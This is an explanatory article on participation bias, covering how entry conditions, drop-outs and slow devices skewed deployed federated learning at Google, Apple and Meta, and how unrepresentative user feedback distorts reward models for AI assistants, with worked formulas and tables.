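# Participation bias in deployed federated learning and what it teaches about learning human preferences

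## Federated learning, preference learning and participation bias

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on many people's devices. A server sends the current model to a batch of phones, each phone improves its copy using the text or clicks stored on it, and the server combines the results. Google researchers named the method in 2016, and the company later used it to train the model that suggests the next word in Gboard, its phone keyboard, while keeping what people typed on their phones.

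Preference learning means training a model on evidence of what people like. Companies that run AI assistants such as ChatGPT use it to learn which answers users want, and then train the assistant to give more of them.

Federated learning and preference learning both depend on who takes part. A phone that never connects to free Wi-Fi adds nothing to the keyboard model, and a user who never presses thumbs-up adds nothing to the record of which answers are good. This matters little if the missing people resemble the contributors. If they differ in what the model is learning, the result is participation bias, the error that arises because contributors are unlike the target population (the people or conversations whose preferences the data should represent). Assistants now have this problem too, and the phone systems are a well-documented case of it because Google's engineers logged which phones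 finished a round of training and which failed.

### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. It runs in rounds. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes a round in Google's production system.

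1. Selection. Phones that met the entry conditions (idle, charging, on free Wi-Fi) checked in with the server. Tens of thousands might do so in a given window, and the server picked a few hundred of them at random. It invited about 30% more than it needed, because some would drop out or finish late.
2. Local training. Each chosen phone downloaded the model's current weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. The phone worked through its own stored examples in small batches, adjusting the weights after each batch to reduce the prediction error.
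3. Reporting. The phone sent back the change in its weights and a count of the examples behind it. The examples themselves stayed put. Once enough phones had reported, the server ignored the rest. If too few reported in time, it abandoned the round.
4. Averaging. The server combined the results into a new model and started again.

The average in the last step is a weighted one. If phone $k$ ends up with weights $w_k$ after training on $n_k$ examples, and the reporting phones hold $n$ examples between them, the new model is

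$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k$$

A phone with 300 stored sentences therefore counts three times as much as a phone with 100. Training the Gboard next-word model took 3,000 such rounds over five days and used 600 million sentences from 1.5 million users.

The weighting already skews the model a little. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) point out in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* that it can give more influence to groups who use the product heavily. The selection step causes a larger problem because it draws at random only from phones that checked in. Federated averaging assumes that every device is equally likely to join and complete a round, and Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledged that their system broke this assumption. McMahan and colleagues, who invented the method, had anticipated the problem. They gave the example of American and British English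 speakers, who plug in their phones at different times, but considered the issue beyond the scope of their paper.

### From feedback to reward model to assistant

An assistant's developer starts from preference signals, which are any user actions the developer treats as evidence of which responses the user prefers. They include explicit feedback, which users give deliberately, like a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers, and implicit feedback, which is behaviour the developer interprets as approval, like copying a response. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* that implicit feedback requires no extra effort from users and accumulates in the logs, but that a missing signal is ambiguous, since someone can read a useful answer and never copy it.

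The developer then trains a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. In the usual set-up, which *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) still follows, each training example consists of a prompt, two candidate responses and a label for the preferred one. The Bradley–Terry model links scores to choices. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two responses, the probability that a rater picks $A$ is

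$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal scores give each response an even chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a chance of about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. With only two responses and plenty of data, if a share $s$ of the votes goes to $A$, the gap $r(A) - r(B)$ settles at $\log\frac{s}{1-s}$, the log of the odds.

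The last stage is training the assistant itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works for ChatGPT. The company has the model write responses to a prompt, rates them with its reward signals, and updates the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal end point of this process, in which each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $e^{\beta r}$. Here $\beta$ sets how strongly training favors responses with higher scores. When $\beta$ is large, a small error in the score $r$ causes a big change in the assistant's behavior.

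Single clicks can shape a model in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta used the heart emoji that people could attach to the company chatbot's replies. About 0.1% of messages got one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which would get a heart, then used its score alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety to train a new version of the assistant. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them. So reactions to about one message in a thousand can change what an assistant writes for everybody, but a count of hearts doesn't show whether the people who read the other 999 wanted the change.

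The usual reward model also takes no input describing the rater. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that, even with unlimited data, such a model ranks each response by its chance of beating the alternatives, averaged over whoever supplied the feedback. They imagine a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college and learns from its own customers, most of whom come from high-income families. In most of the feedback, customers judge information about Pell Grants (US aid for low-income students) less useful than other content, so the chatbot offers less of it, which hurts the students who need it.

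### The size of the bias

Give each person in the target population two numbers. Let $p$ be their participation probability, the chance that they contribute (statisticians call it the propensity). Let $u$ be the quantity of interest, say 1 if they prefer concise answers and 0 if they prefer detailed ones. Write $E$ for an average over the whole population of $N$ people. The expected number of participants is $N \cdot E[p]$, and the expected total of $u$ among them is $N \cdot E[pu]$. In a large population the participants' average is then very nearly $E[pu]/E[p]$. Subtracting the population average leaves

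$$\frac{E[pu]}{E[p]} - E[u] = \frac{E[pu] - E[p]\,E[u]}{E[p]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p,u)}{E[p]}$$

The covariance in the numerator is positive if people with high $u$ tend to take part more, negative if they tend to take part less, and zero if the two are uncorrelated. The denominator is the average participation rate, so when few people contribute, even a small covariance can cause a large bias. Bethlehem (2009) used this formula in *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?* to analyse polls that anyone could join. The formula is approximate for those polls because actual turnout varies by chance. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, replaced each person's probability with a 1 if they took part and a 0 if they didn't, which makes the formula exact for any dataset.

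Suppose an assistant has 1,000,000 users, of whom 600,000 prefer concise answers and 400,000 prefer detailed ones. The first group gives feedback at a rate of 1% and the second at 3%. Concise answers then get 6,000 votes and detailed ones get 12,000, so concise answers get 33% of the vote even though 60% of users prefer them. In the formula, the average participation rate is 0.018 and $E[pu]$ is 0.006, so the covariance is 0.006 − 0.018 × 0.6 = −0.0048. Dividing by 0.018 gives −0.267, which matches the shortfall of 27 percentage points.

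A reward model trained on these votes ranks the two kinds of answer in the wrong order. The score gap in favour of concise answers should be $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41, but is $\log(6{,}000/12{,}000)$, or −0.69. The error of −1.10 is the log of the ratio between the two participation rates, 1% and 3%. Optimisation then widens the error. If an assistant starts out giving each kind of answer half the time and $\beta$ is 5, correct scores would lead it to answer concisely 88% of the time, but the scores from the feedback reduce that to 3%.

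The same formula applies to the phones. Let $u$ be one number in the update that a phone would send back, and count stored examples instead of phones to match the weighting. The formula then gives the difference between the update the server computes and the one it would have computed if every phone had taken part. As long as the same kinds of phone are missing, this difference has the same sign in every round and does not cancel out.

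Developers can't use the formula to measure the bias from the feedback alone, because the covariance also depends on the people who gave none. For this reason, Flygare and Hedlin call the covariance hard to estimate in *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias*. A developer who has only the 18,000 votes sees a two-to-one majority for detail.

### Three relations between participation and preference

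How much harm this does, and whether anyone can undo it, depends on why people take part.

Participation may be unrelated to preference. If everyone in the example gave feedback at a rate of 1.8%, concise answers would get about 10,800 of 18,000 votes, which is the correct 60%. The average would be right apart from sampling error, and so would the reward model. But this holds only for the preference being measured. People who leave hearts might have typical preferences about answer length but enjoy a gushing tone more or less than most users do.

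Participation may instead differ between groups that the developer can tell apart, but be unrelated to preference within each group. Suppose 0.75% of phone users and 3.25% of laptop users give feedback, regardless of what they prefer, and most people who like concise answers use phones. The table compares the votes in this case with those in a second case, where the device has no effect and people give feedback at a rate of 1% or 3% depending on their preference.

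| | Users (concise / detailed) | Votes if the rate depends on device | Votes if the rate depends on preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 540,000 / 40,000 | 4,050 / 300 | 5,400 / 1,200 |
| Laptop | 60,000 / 360,000 | 1,950 / 11,700 | 600 / 10,800 |
| All | 600,000 / 400,000 | 6,000 / 12,000 | 6,000 / 12,000 |

When device explains participation, the overall figure is still wrong at 33%, but the figure for each device is right. For example, 93% of phone users prefer concise answers, the same share as among phone users who voted. Averaging the two groups' figures, weighted by their true sizes, gives the correct overall figure of 60%. A reward model that takes the device as an input, and is flexible enough to use it, learns the correct scores for both groups, though less precisely for phone users, who cast a quarter of the votes but make up well over half the users. A reward model without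 that input learns the pooled 33%.

Every reward model takes the prompt as an input, which helps. Wang and colleagues observe that people copy good answers to factual questions but rarely copy anything from a casual chat. If the kind of conversation fully explains this difference, the prompt contains the information the model needs. Sverchkov writes in *Testing Bias of Mean Estimates Due to Not Missing at Random Nonresponse* that most survey corrections rely on an assumption of this sort, and that it often fails in practice.

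It fails when participation depends on the preference itself, as in the table's last column. Statisticians call such data missing not at random. The votes are then wrong within each group as well, with concise answers getting 82% on phones instead of 93%, and 5% on laptops instead of 14%. Averaging the groups by their true sizes gives about 50%, which is closer to the true 60% than the raw 33% is, but still ten points short. A reward model that conditions on the device has the full error of −1.10 on both devices.

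*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) argues that ratings of assistants are like this, because people respond when something delights them or, far more often, when something breaks. That is plausible, but the votes alone cannot confirm it, because the totals are identical in the two worlds. Even with the breakdown by device, a developer who sees 5,400 votes against 1,200 on phones cannot tell from those numbers that the true split is 540,000 to 40,000.

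### Why more data does not remove the bias

If the assistant grows to ten million users with the same habits, concise answers get 60,000 of 180,000 votes, which is still 33%. The result is also 33% if the original million users give feedback ten times as often, at rates of 10% and 30%, because the covariance and the average rate both rise tenfold and their ratio stays the same. In both cases, only the random error shrinks. The 95% margin of error falls from 0.7 to 0.2 percentage points, so the developer grows more certain of a figure that is 27 points off. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

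His version of the formula shows where the size of a dataset comes in. If $f$ is the fraction of the population that took part, $\sigma$ is the spread of $u$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between $u$ and taking part, then

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

The number of votes appears only as a fraction of the population. Collecting more votes can therefore make the estimate accurate only when nearly everyone votes, and until then even a small correlation can cause a large error. In the example, $\rho$ is just −0.07. Meng used a survey from the 2016 US presidential election to estimate the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and reporting a voting preference, and got about −0.005. With that correlation, answers from 1% of the country's eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be only as accurate as a simple random sample of about 400 people,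 their equivalent random sample. For the 18,000 votes on concise and detailed answers, the equivalent random sample is between three and four users.

More votes from the users who prefer concise answers would change the result. If they gave feedback at 3% like everyone else, they would add 12,000 votes, and the result would be 18,000 out of 30,000, or 60%.

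## What entry conditions did to participation on phones

Google's engineers chose the entry conditions for federated learning so that training would not drain phone owners' batteries, slow their phones or use their mobile data. These conditions also determined whose data trained the models. The most detailed account of this effect concerns a Gboard feature that Google trained in 2018. Google has rebuilt much of the system since then, but a phone still has to be charging and on Wi-Fi to take part.

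### Google's conditions in 2019

A phone had to be idle, charging and on an unmetered network (in practice, Wi-Fi), and it needed a recent version of Android and at least 2 GB of memory. Bonawitz and colleagues explain that a training job stopped if the phone was no longer idle, charging and connected, for example because the owner picked it up.

The charging condition makes a phone less likely to participate but doesn't rule it out, since an owner may charge it overnight one day and forget the next. A phone that fails the memory or Android requirement can't participate at all, so its owner is excluded until they get a better one. The Wi-Fi condition can exclude people almost as completely, since Bonawitz and colleagues note that in some countries most people rarely have access to an unmetered network. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) uses the term participation bias for cases like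 these, in which only well-resourced devices can contribute much to training.

Participation followed a daily cycle because phones are mostly idle and charging at night. The system had about 10 million active phones a day, and up to 10,000 of them took part at once. In a mostly American population, four times as many phones took part at the busiest time of day as at the quietest. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* points out that the cycle also creates a strong geographic bias, because local time depends on longitude and most of the phones available at any moment are in places where it is night.

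The cycle also slows training. In *Semi-Cyclic Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Eichner and colleagues (2019) modelled a system that alternates between learning from a large block of daytime phones and a large block of night-time phones. They showed that every method that improves a model step by step learns more slowly from data in this order than from data in random order.

### The Gboard query-suggestion study

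*Applied Federated Learning* (Yang, Andrew and colleagues, 2018) describes one of the first commercial uses of federated learning, from training to launch. Google used it in a feature that suggested web searches as people typed. Someone who typed "Let's eat at Charlie's" might be offered a search for nearby restaurants of that name. A model trained on Google's servers proposed the searches, and Google wanted a second model to filter out the poor ones.

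The filter was a logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability, in this case the probability that the user would click a suggestion. The inputs included the user's past clicks, the first model's score for the suggestion, the hour and the day of the week. Gboard displayed a suggestion only if the predicted probability passed a threshold. Each phone recorded the suggestions it had displayed and whether its owner clicked or ignored them, and the filter was trained on these records without Google seeing them.

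Google applied the same entry conditions as in 2019, with a minimum of Android 5.0. It also limited training to phones set to US or Canadian English. The target was one round of 100 phones every five minutes. Phones had two minutes to report, and at least 80% of them had to do so.

#### Who trained by day and by night

Most rounds finished around midnight Pacific time, and hardly any finished around noon. Fewer phones qualified at midday, and other training jobs were competing for them. The filter's loss, a measure of its prediction error, was highest during the day and lower at night.

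A phone trains on records it stored earlier, so the hour at which it trains depends on when its owner charges it, not on when the owner saw the suggestions. The higher daytime loss therefore suggests that different people were taking part during the day. Yang and colleagues gave two reasons why they might be different. Phones that charge during the day may be older and have worn batteries, and many of the phones that trained during the American day were in or around India, where it was evening.

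Google included the phones in India by accident. It used the language setting to select users in the United States and Canada, but many phones in India come set to US English and their owners never change it. Google fixed this in later versions of the system. Yang and colleagues also attribute the low number of completed rounds partly to less reliable power and networks in these markets.

The daily swing in loss suggests that participation was correlated with what the model was learning, but it is weak evidence of how large any participation bias was. Daytime users' clicks may have been harder to predict no matter which phones had trained the model. The swing is also a difference between two groups of participants, and neither group includes phones that never met the conditions.

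#### Expected and live results

Before launch, Google used phones to estimate the filter's effects at three thresholds. It then tested two of those thresholds on live users with the same language settings. The table gives the results relative to Gboard without the filter. Click-through rate is the share of displayed suggestions that users click.

| Threshold | Result | Gain in click-through rate | Suggestions still displayed | Clicks kept |
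|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Expected | 3.01% | 93.44% | 96.25% |
| Middle | Expected | 17.40% | 75.60% | 88.76% |
| Middle | Live | 14.52% | 67.33% | 77.11% |
| High | Expected | 42.19% | 28.45% | 40.45% |
| High | Live | 33.95% | 24.18% | 32.39% |

The gain in click-through rate can be calculated from the other two columns. At the middle threshold, the filter was expected to keep 88.76% of clicks while displaying 75.60% of suggestions, a gain of 17.4% (88.76 / 75.60 = 1.174).

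Live users got a little over four-fifths of the expected gain at both thresholds, which Yang and colleagues called a slight drop. The loss of clicks looks worse, because at the middle threshold Google expected the filter to reduce clicks by 11% and it reduced them by 23%. The filter hid about a third of all suggestions instead of the expected quarter, including many that people would have clicked. The click-through rate only partly reflects this loss, because hiding a suggestion that would have been clicked lowers both the number clicked and the number displayed.

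The estimates did not show the problem because they came from phones that were idle, charging and on Wi-Fi, like the phones used for training. They could not show how the model would work for people unlike those who trained it.

Yang and colleagues offered several explanations for the shortfall:

- Training favoured users with reliable power and unmetered networks, which many people in developing countries lack.
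- Training required 2 GB of memory, but Google gave the filter to phones with any amount.
- The server closed a round once 80% of the phones had reported, which favoured newer phones with stable connections.
- Users' behaviour or the suggestions may have changed between training and launch.

They also considered whether the same phones had both trained and evaluated the filter, which would have made the estimates too favorable, but they expected an overlap of less than 0.1%.

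They tested none of these explanations separately. Comparing live results on phones with more and less than 2 GB of memory would have directly tested one of them. Some or all of the gap could be due to the passage of time, which has nothing to do with who took part. The phones in India are a weaker explanation than they first seem, because the live test used the same language rule and so included them too. They could still have contributed if poor connections made them rarer in training than among live users. So the study shows that a model can do noticeably worse in use than in tests on eligible phones, but it doesn't show how much of the difference came from participation bias.

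### Whether the bias mattered in practice

A year later, Bonawitz and colleagues discussed the same risk for Google's whole system and wrote, "So far, we have not observed this to be an issue in practice." Before launching any model, Google ran a live A/B test in which some users got the new model and others kept the old one. Bonawitz and colleagues argued that this test would have caught any model that bias had made worse. They added that whether bias causes problems probably depends on the application and the population, and they called for wider measurement of the effect.

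This statement is compatible with the query-suggestion study. The filter fell almost a fifth short of its forecast but still raised the click-through rate, so it passed the kind of test that Bonawitz and colleagues had in mind. They knew about the study, because they cite it as an application of their system, and Hubert Eichner and Daniel Ramage co-wrote both papers. They probably used "an issue" to mean a model too poor to launch.

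An A/B test against the old model shows whether users are better off on average, but not how good the model would have been if everyone had contributed. The average can also rise while people with old phones do worse. Breaking the results down by memory, country or type of connection could reveal this, but neither paper reports such a breakdown.

*Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction* (Hard, Rao and colleagues, 2018) provides better evidence on Google's side. It compares two versions of Gboard's next-word model, one trained on phones that met the entry conditions and one trained on Google's servers with text that users had agreed to share. In a live test, the first suggestion matched the word the user typed 5.82% of the time with the phone-trained version and 5.76% with the server-trained one, each with a margin of error of 0.03 points. The older system's rate was 5.24%. If the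 entry conditions had badly distorted the training data, the phone-trained version should have done worse than it did.

The server-trained version was biased too, because its text came only from people who had opted in, and only from Google's own apps. The test therefore compared two datasets, neither of which was a random sample of Gboard users. The phone-trained model's advantage shrank outside the eligible phones, as the filter's had. It beat the server-trained model by a relative 5% on text stored on those phones and by 1% in live use, although the two tests measured accuracy differently.

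Leaving some people out may also do little harm to next-word prediction, because people who share a language share most of its common phrases. Whether someone clicks on a restaurant search probably depends more on who they are and where they live.

Later versions of the query filter were much better. The third raised the click-through rate by 51.49% in live use and kept 82.01% of clicks, after Google had trained it for longer, on more users' data and with a better reading of the typed text. Participation bias did not stop Google from building useful models. Google's statement is credible for average quality on a keyboard, but there is almost no evidence either way about quality for people whose phones could not take part.

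### Apple's consent requirement

In *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization*, Paulik, Seigel and colleagues (2021) describe a similar system at Apple that also required a device's owner to have opted in to Apple's data collection program. The device had to be idle, connected to power and on an unmetered network. They warned that both the consent rule and these physical conditions could introduce bias, and pointed to live A/B tests as a way to detect it.

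Requiring consent could cause a different bias from requiring that phones be charging. Few people think about machine learning when they decide when to charge their phones, but they do choose whether to share data, and those who refuse may use their phones differently from those who agree. Apple would have had little data for comparing the two groups, because when an owner opted out, the system erased the records it had stored on the device for this purpose and stored no new ones.

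Apple designed the system mainly to adjust the settings of existing features, and only later added neural network training. For news recommendations, the phone recorded which headlines its owner tapped. Apple's server sent out a range of values for each setting, such as how quickly an old article loses its ranking. Each phone tried random combinations of these values, checked how well they would have predicted its owner's taps, and returned the scores. The server narrowed the ranges around the best results and repeated the process.

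Good scores on participating phones did not translate directly into live gains, so Apple needed live tests. One run cut the prediction error by 86% and raised daily article views by 1.98%, with no significant change in the time people spent in the app. Another cut the error by only 23% but raised views by 1.87% and time spent by 0.90%. The runs used different definitions of a liked article, so their error figures are not strictly comparable.

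Speech recognition posed a problem closer to the one AI assistants face. To measure errors, Apple needed to know what people had actually said. Paulik and colleagues decided against using people's corrections to transcripts because the data would consist mostly of mistakes that users had noticed and bothered to fix. They also saw drawbacks in asking users for ratings, which depend on goodwill and may be inconsistent between people. Instead, they had a model estimate how likely each transcribed word was to be right.

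By that estimate, the error rate was 13.1% across 300,000 requests on users' devices, but 12.1% on a test set that Apple kept centrally. This time Apple found the cause of the gap: recordings with only background noise had been removed from the central set but not from the devices. Apple then checked the finished system without relying on the estimates. It drew a random sample of several thousand live requests, focused on those that the personalised system had changed, and had human graders transcribe them. Where the transcript contained words from the user's own vocabulary, such as names of contacts, the error rate fell from 24.4% to 20.1%.

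### Conditions in 2025 and 2026

The fourfold daily swing, the query-suggestion results and Apple's 2021 description of its system are out of date, but some of the conditions behind them still exist.

Apple still requires consent for at least some of this work. *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (2025) describes how Apple learns what people write about without collecting their emails. Apple sends numerical summaries of artificial emails to a small number of devices. Each device reports, with some random noise, which summary most resembles its owner's recent emails. Apple uses the summaries selected most often to create test and training data for features such as email summaries. Only devices whose owners have opted in to Device Analytics take part, so those owners' emails determine which topics count as common. Apple's *Device Analytics & Privacy*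 (December 2025) confirms that sharing depends on consent and that users can turn it off.

Simulating federated training does not show how entry conditions affect participation. *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that picks which app should handle a request to Apple's virtual assistant. Before training it on devices, the team simulated the training with records that Apple already held, partly to decide how many devices each round would need. A simulation like this can show how much data a model needs, but it leaves out the owners who never opt in or never charge their phones at the right time.

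Google, by contrast, turns on federated learning in Gboard by default and lets users turn it off, according to its current help page, *Learn how Gboard gets better*. Gboard uses it only while the phone is charging, connected to Wi-Fi and not in use, the same conditions as in 2019. The page lists no minimum memory or Android version, so it is unclear whether the 2 GB memory rule still applies.

In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023), Xu, Zhang and colleagues report that Google had begun sorting phones by location as well as language, which should keep a phone in India out of a model for the United States. Google had also begun making each phone wait before it could train again, and set the wait in multiples of 24 hours because participation was still uneven over the day. With a 36-hour wait, a phone that trained at midnight would become eligible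 at noon, when its owner was probably using it.

Xu and colleagues were mainly concerned with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a model can reveal about any one person. The usual way to get a strong guarantee requires the server to choose phones uniformly at random, which it cannot do when phones have to be charging and on an unmetered network. They used an algorithm that doesn't need random selection. This solved the privacy problem but did not make the participants more representative. Google could only estimate the number of phones in each population, and its estimates ranged from 0.8 million to 16.6 million.

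Participation was uneven even among phones that met the entry conditions. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest figures, from a Japanese keyboard model that Google trained over 38 days. In that time, the server detected 35.5 million phones that were on Wi-Fi, plugged in and sufficiently charged. Only 8.5 million of them, or 24%, contributed. Another 20.5 million never received a training job, and 6.5 million received at least one but never finished any. Training took 3,000 rounds of 6,500 phones each, or 19.5 million contributions, so the phones that took part contributed 2.3 times each on average.

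The server was more likely to pick phones that were available often or when few others were. Suppose 100,000 phones are waiting at midnight and 25,000 at noon, the same fourfold difference as in 2019. If the server picks 6,500 for a round, each phone has a 6.5% chance of being picked at midnight and a 26% chance at noon. Night-time phones may still supply most of the data, because there are more of them and rounds finish faster, but an individual phone that charges at noon can have more influence than one that charges at midnight.

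Google has replaced this system for some Gboard models. In the new design, a phone encrypts its training examples and uploads them once. The server later trains the model inside secure hardware that can decrypt the examples only for programs that Google has published for outsiders to inspect. For the Japanese model, Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Phones no longer have to be available at the same time, and interruptions rarely matter because an upload takes much less work than training. As a result, the time of day a phone charges has little effect on how much its examples count, as long as it uploads them before training begins.

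Wider participation did not obviously improve the keyboard. In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, the new system's English model did about as well as the existing one on typing speed and on how often people changed words. This gives some support to Google's view that the earlier bias did little harm on average. But the new model also had a privacy guarantee about three times as strict, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and better coverage could have offset that loss.

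Daly and colleagues describe participation as unbiased across the 17.8 million uploads, not across all Gboard users. Phones still need Wi-Fi and power to upload, and owners can still opt out. Even the total of 35.5 million covers only phones that met the physical conditions at some point, so people whose phones never meet them are missing from both the total and the model.

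## What dropped and slow devices did to the trained models

A phone could meet the entry conditions, receive an invitation from the server and still contribute nothing to a round. Bonawitz and colleagues report that, on average, 6% to 10% of Google's devices dropped out, because of computation errors, lost connections or owners picking up or unplugging their phones. Drop-outs were more common during the day.

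Phones that finished late wasted more work than phones that dropped out. In Google's log of about 1.5 million training sessions from one population, 75% of sessions ended with an accepted update and 2% with an interruption. In another 22%, the phone finished training but the server rejected its update because the round had already closed.

### Over-selection

Those rejections were a result of over-selection, which means inviting more devices than a round needs and discarding the updates that arrive last. Avent and colleagues give the standard calculation. If a round needs $M$ updates and a fraction $d$ of the invited devices will fail to deliver one, the server should invite

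$$M' = \frac{M}{1-d}$$

For 100 updates and a drop-out rate of 20%, that makes 100 / 0.8 = 125 invitations, of which 25 fail and 100 succeed.

Google invited 30% more phones than it needed, a larger surplus than drop-outs alone required. At a drop-out rate of 6% to 10%, 107 to 112 invitations would have been enough to get 100 updates. Of the 130 phones invited, about 8 to 13 dropped out, and another 17 to 22 were still working when the hundredth update arrived. Google included the surplus so that a round could end without waiting for the slowest phones.

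The phones that finish last differ systematically from the rest, because training time depends on a phone's processor, its connection and the number of examples it has stored. If two phones are the same model but one has 200 stored messages and the other has 2,000, the second needs about ten times as long to train, so it will usually be among the last to report in any round it joins. Avent and colleagues call the result survival bias, and warn that models for ranking content might learn too little from the most engaged users, who produce the most data.

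Devices with more data are less likely to participate. Because federated averaging weights each update by its number of examples, the server is discarding some of the updates that would have carried the most weight. The model is therefore biased wherever heavy users write or click differently from light ones.

### Meta's Papaya experiment

*PAPAYA* (Huba, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect on real users. Meta used Papaya, its production system for federated learning, to train a next-word model on a population of nearly 100 million Android phones, with the same charging, idleness and Wi-Fi conditions as Google's. Training time varied more than 100-fold between phones. When Meta put 1,000 phones in a round and waited for them all, the average round took 21 times as long as the average phone.

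The slowest phones often held the most training examples. To find out how the training method affected their owners, Meta trained the model in three ways, using 1 million phone updates each time. One version waited for every phone in the round, one over-selected by 30% as Google did, and one was asynchronous, with no rounds. The table gives each model's perplexity on text it had not trained on. A perplexity of 60 corresponds to guessing among 60 equally likely words, so lower is better.

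| Training method | All users | Users at the 75th percentile of data volume | Users at the 99th percentile | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for every phone | 68.38 | 66.64 | 47.82 | 130.60 |
| Over-selection | 72.97 | 73.10 | 73.24 | 18.63 |
| Asynchronous | 57.32 | 55.71 | 38.51 | 18.28 |

Compared with waiting for slow devices, over-selection raised perplexity by 6.7% across all users and by 53% for those at the 99th percentile. The model trained by waiting was much better at predicting heavy users' words than other people's, and over-selection eliminated that advantage. A developer who looked only at the average would have seen training run seven times as fast with a small loss of quality, and would have missed the much larger loss for the people who typed most.

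A small change in the mix of phones was enough to cause this. Huba and colleagues compared the cumulative distributions of participating phones under each method. The largest gap between over-selection and waiting was 6.6 percentage points, compared with 0.09 points between asynchronous training and waiting. The small change probably had this effect because the missing phones were concentrated among those with the most data.

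The waiting version ran for more than five days and the over-selecting version for less than one, so waiting gave Meta several nights to reach people. This possible flaw in the comparison is unlikely to explain the loss, because the asynchronous version took only about 18 hours and still reached nearly the same mix of phones as waiting did.

The waiting version is less representative of the whole population than Huba and colleagues assume. Every method excluded phones that never met the entry conditions, and the very slowest phones could also be missing from every method because Meta stopped any phone that trained for longer than four minutes. The 53% therefore includes only the damage from over-selection, not any from these other exclusions.

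### How asynchronous training kept the slow phones

Papaya's asynchronous method, FedBuff, replaces rounds with a buffer. Each phone downloads the current model, trains it and uploads an update when it finishes, and another phone immediately takes its place. The server stores the updates in the buffer as they arrive. Once it has a set number, such as 100, it averages them into a new version of the model and starts filling the buffer again. Slow phones don't delay the others, because they can keep training and have their updates included in a later version.

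The drawback is that a slow phone's update is stale, because the phone started from a version of the model that the server has since replaced. If the server has produced $s$ new versions in the meantime, Papaya multiplies the update's weight by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s}}$$

In one of Meta's set-ups, 1,300 phones trained at once and the server made a new version of the model after every 100 updates. A typical update would then be about 13 versions old on arrival. A phone that took four times as long would return an update about 52 versions old, which would count roughly half as much as the typical one. Papaya also stops phones whose updates would be more than a set number of versions old. Slow phones are therefore still at some disadvantage, although heavy users still got better predictions than other users under this method.

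Asynchronous training also made privacy harder to protect. Both companies used secure aggregation, which lets the server see the sum of many updates but not any individual update. The usual version takes a fixed group of phones through several steps together, and Bonawitz and colleagues gave this as one reason Google chose synchronous rounds. Meta had to design a new version that relies on trusted hardware, a sealed area of a processor that the server's operator cannot read. It also had to build a server that could produce new models up to 30 times as often.

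The asynchronous model did well partly because participation was fairer, but much of its advantage came from producing new versions more often. It beat the waiting version by a wide margin even though both drew on the same mix of phones. A million phone updates make 10,000 new versions in batches of 100 but only 1,000 in batches of 1,000.

Huba and colleagues separated the effect of discarding late phones from the effect of more frequent updates by running asynchronous training with batches of 1,000, the same size as in the over-selecting version. After ten hours, the training loss was 3.4% lower than with over-selection. Going back to batches of 100 lowered it by another 3.5%. Asynchronous training reached a target loss 4.3 times as fast as over-selection, and Huba and colleagues attributed about half of the speed-up to more frequent updates and the rest to avoiding bias. Comparing the asynchronous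 model directly with the over-selecting one would therefore exaggerate the harm from discarding late phones.

### A simulation with records from 136,000 phones

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2020) simulated federated training in *Characterizing Impacts of Heterogeneity in Federated Learning upon Large-Scale Smartphone Data*, so they could measure how unevenly individual phones took part, which Meta's results do not show. They collected a week of records from 136,000 users of a keyboard app, mostly in Southeast Asia and Latin America. The records showed when each phone was charging, on Wi-Fi and locked.

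They then simulated federated training on two image tasks and two next-word tasks. The simulated phones became available and dropped out according to the records, and differed in speed as real phones do. For comparison, they ran the same training with ideal phones that were always available and equally fast.

In the realistic setting, more than 30% of phones never took part before the model converged, which took 6 to 24 hours. The most active 30% did 81% of the computation, compared with 54% in the ideal setting. In an average round, 11.6% of the chosen phones failed to deliver an update, a little above Google's drop-out rate.

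A phone's absence from training is not harmful in itself. Meta used 1 million updates from a pool of nearly 100 million phones, so about 99% of phones contributed nothing to any one model. This did little damage when the server waited for every phone it had invited, because the phones that responded were a fair sample of those it could have invited.

#### What the accuracy losses mean

On text from the keyboard app, realistic conditions reduced accuracy by a relative average of 9.2%. In one comparison, accuracy fell from 9.86% to 9.28%, a drop of about 0.6 percentage points that Yang and colleagues report as a 5.9% loss. The average relative losses on the other three datasets ranged from 0.5% to 4%.

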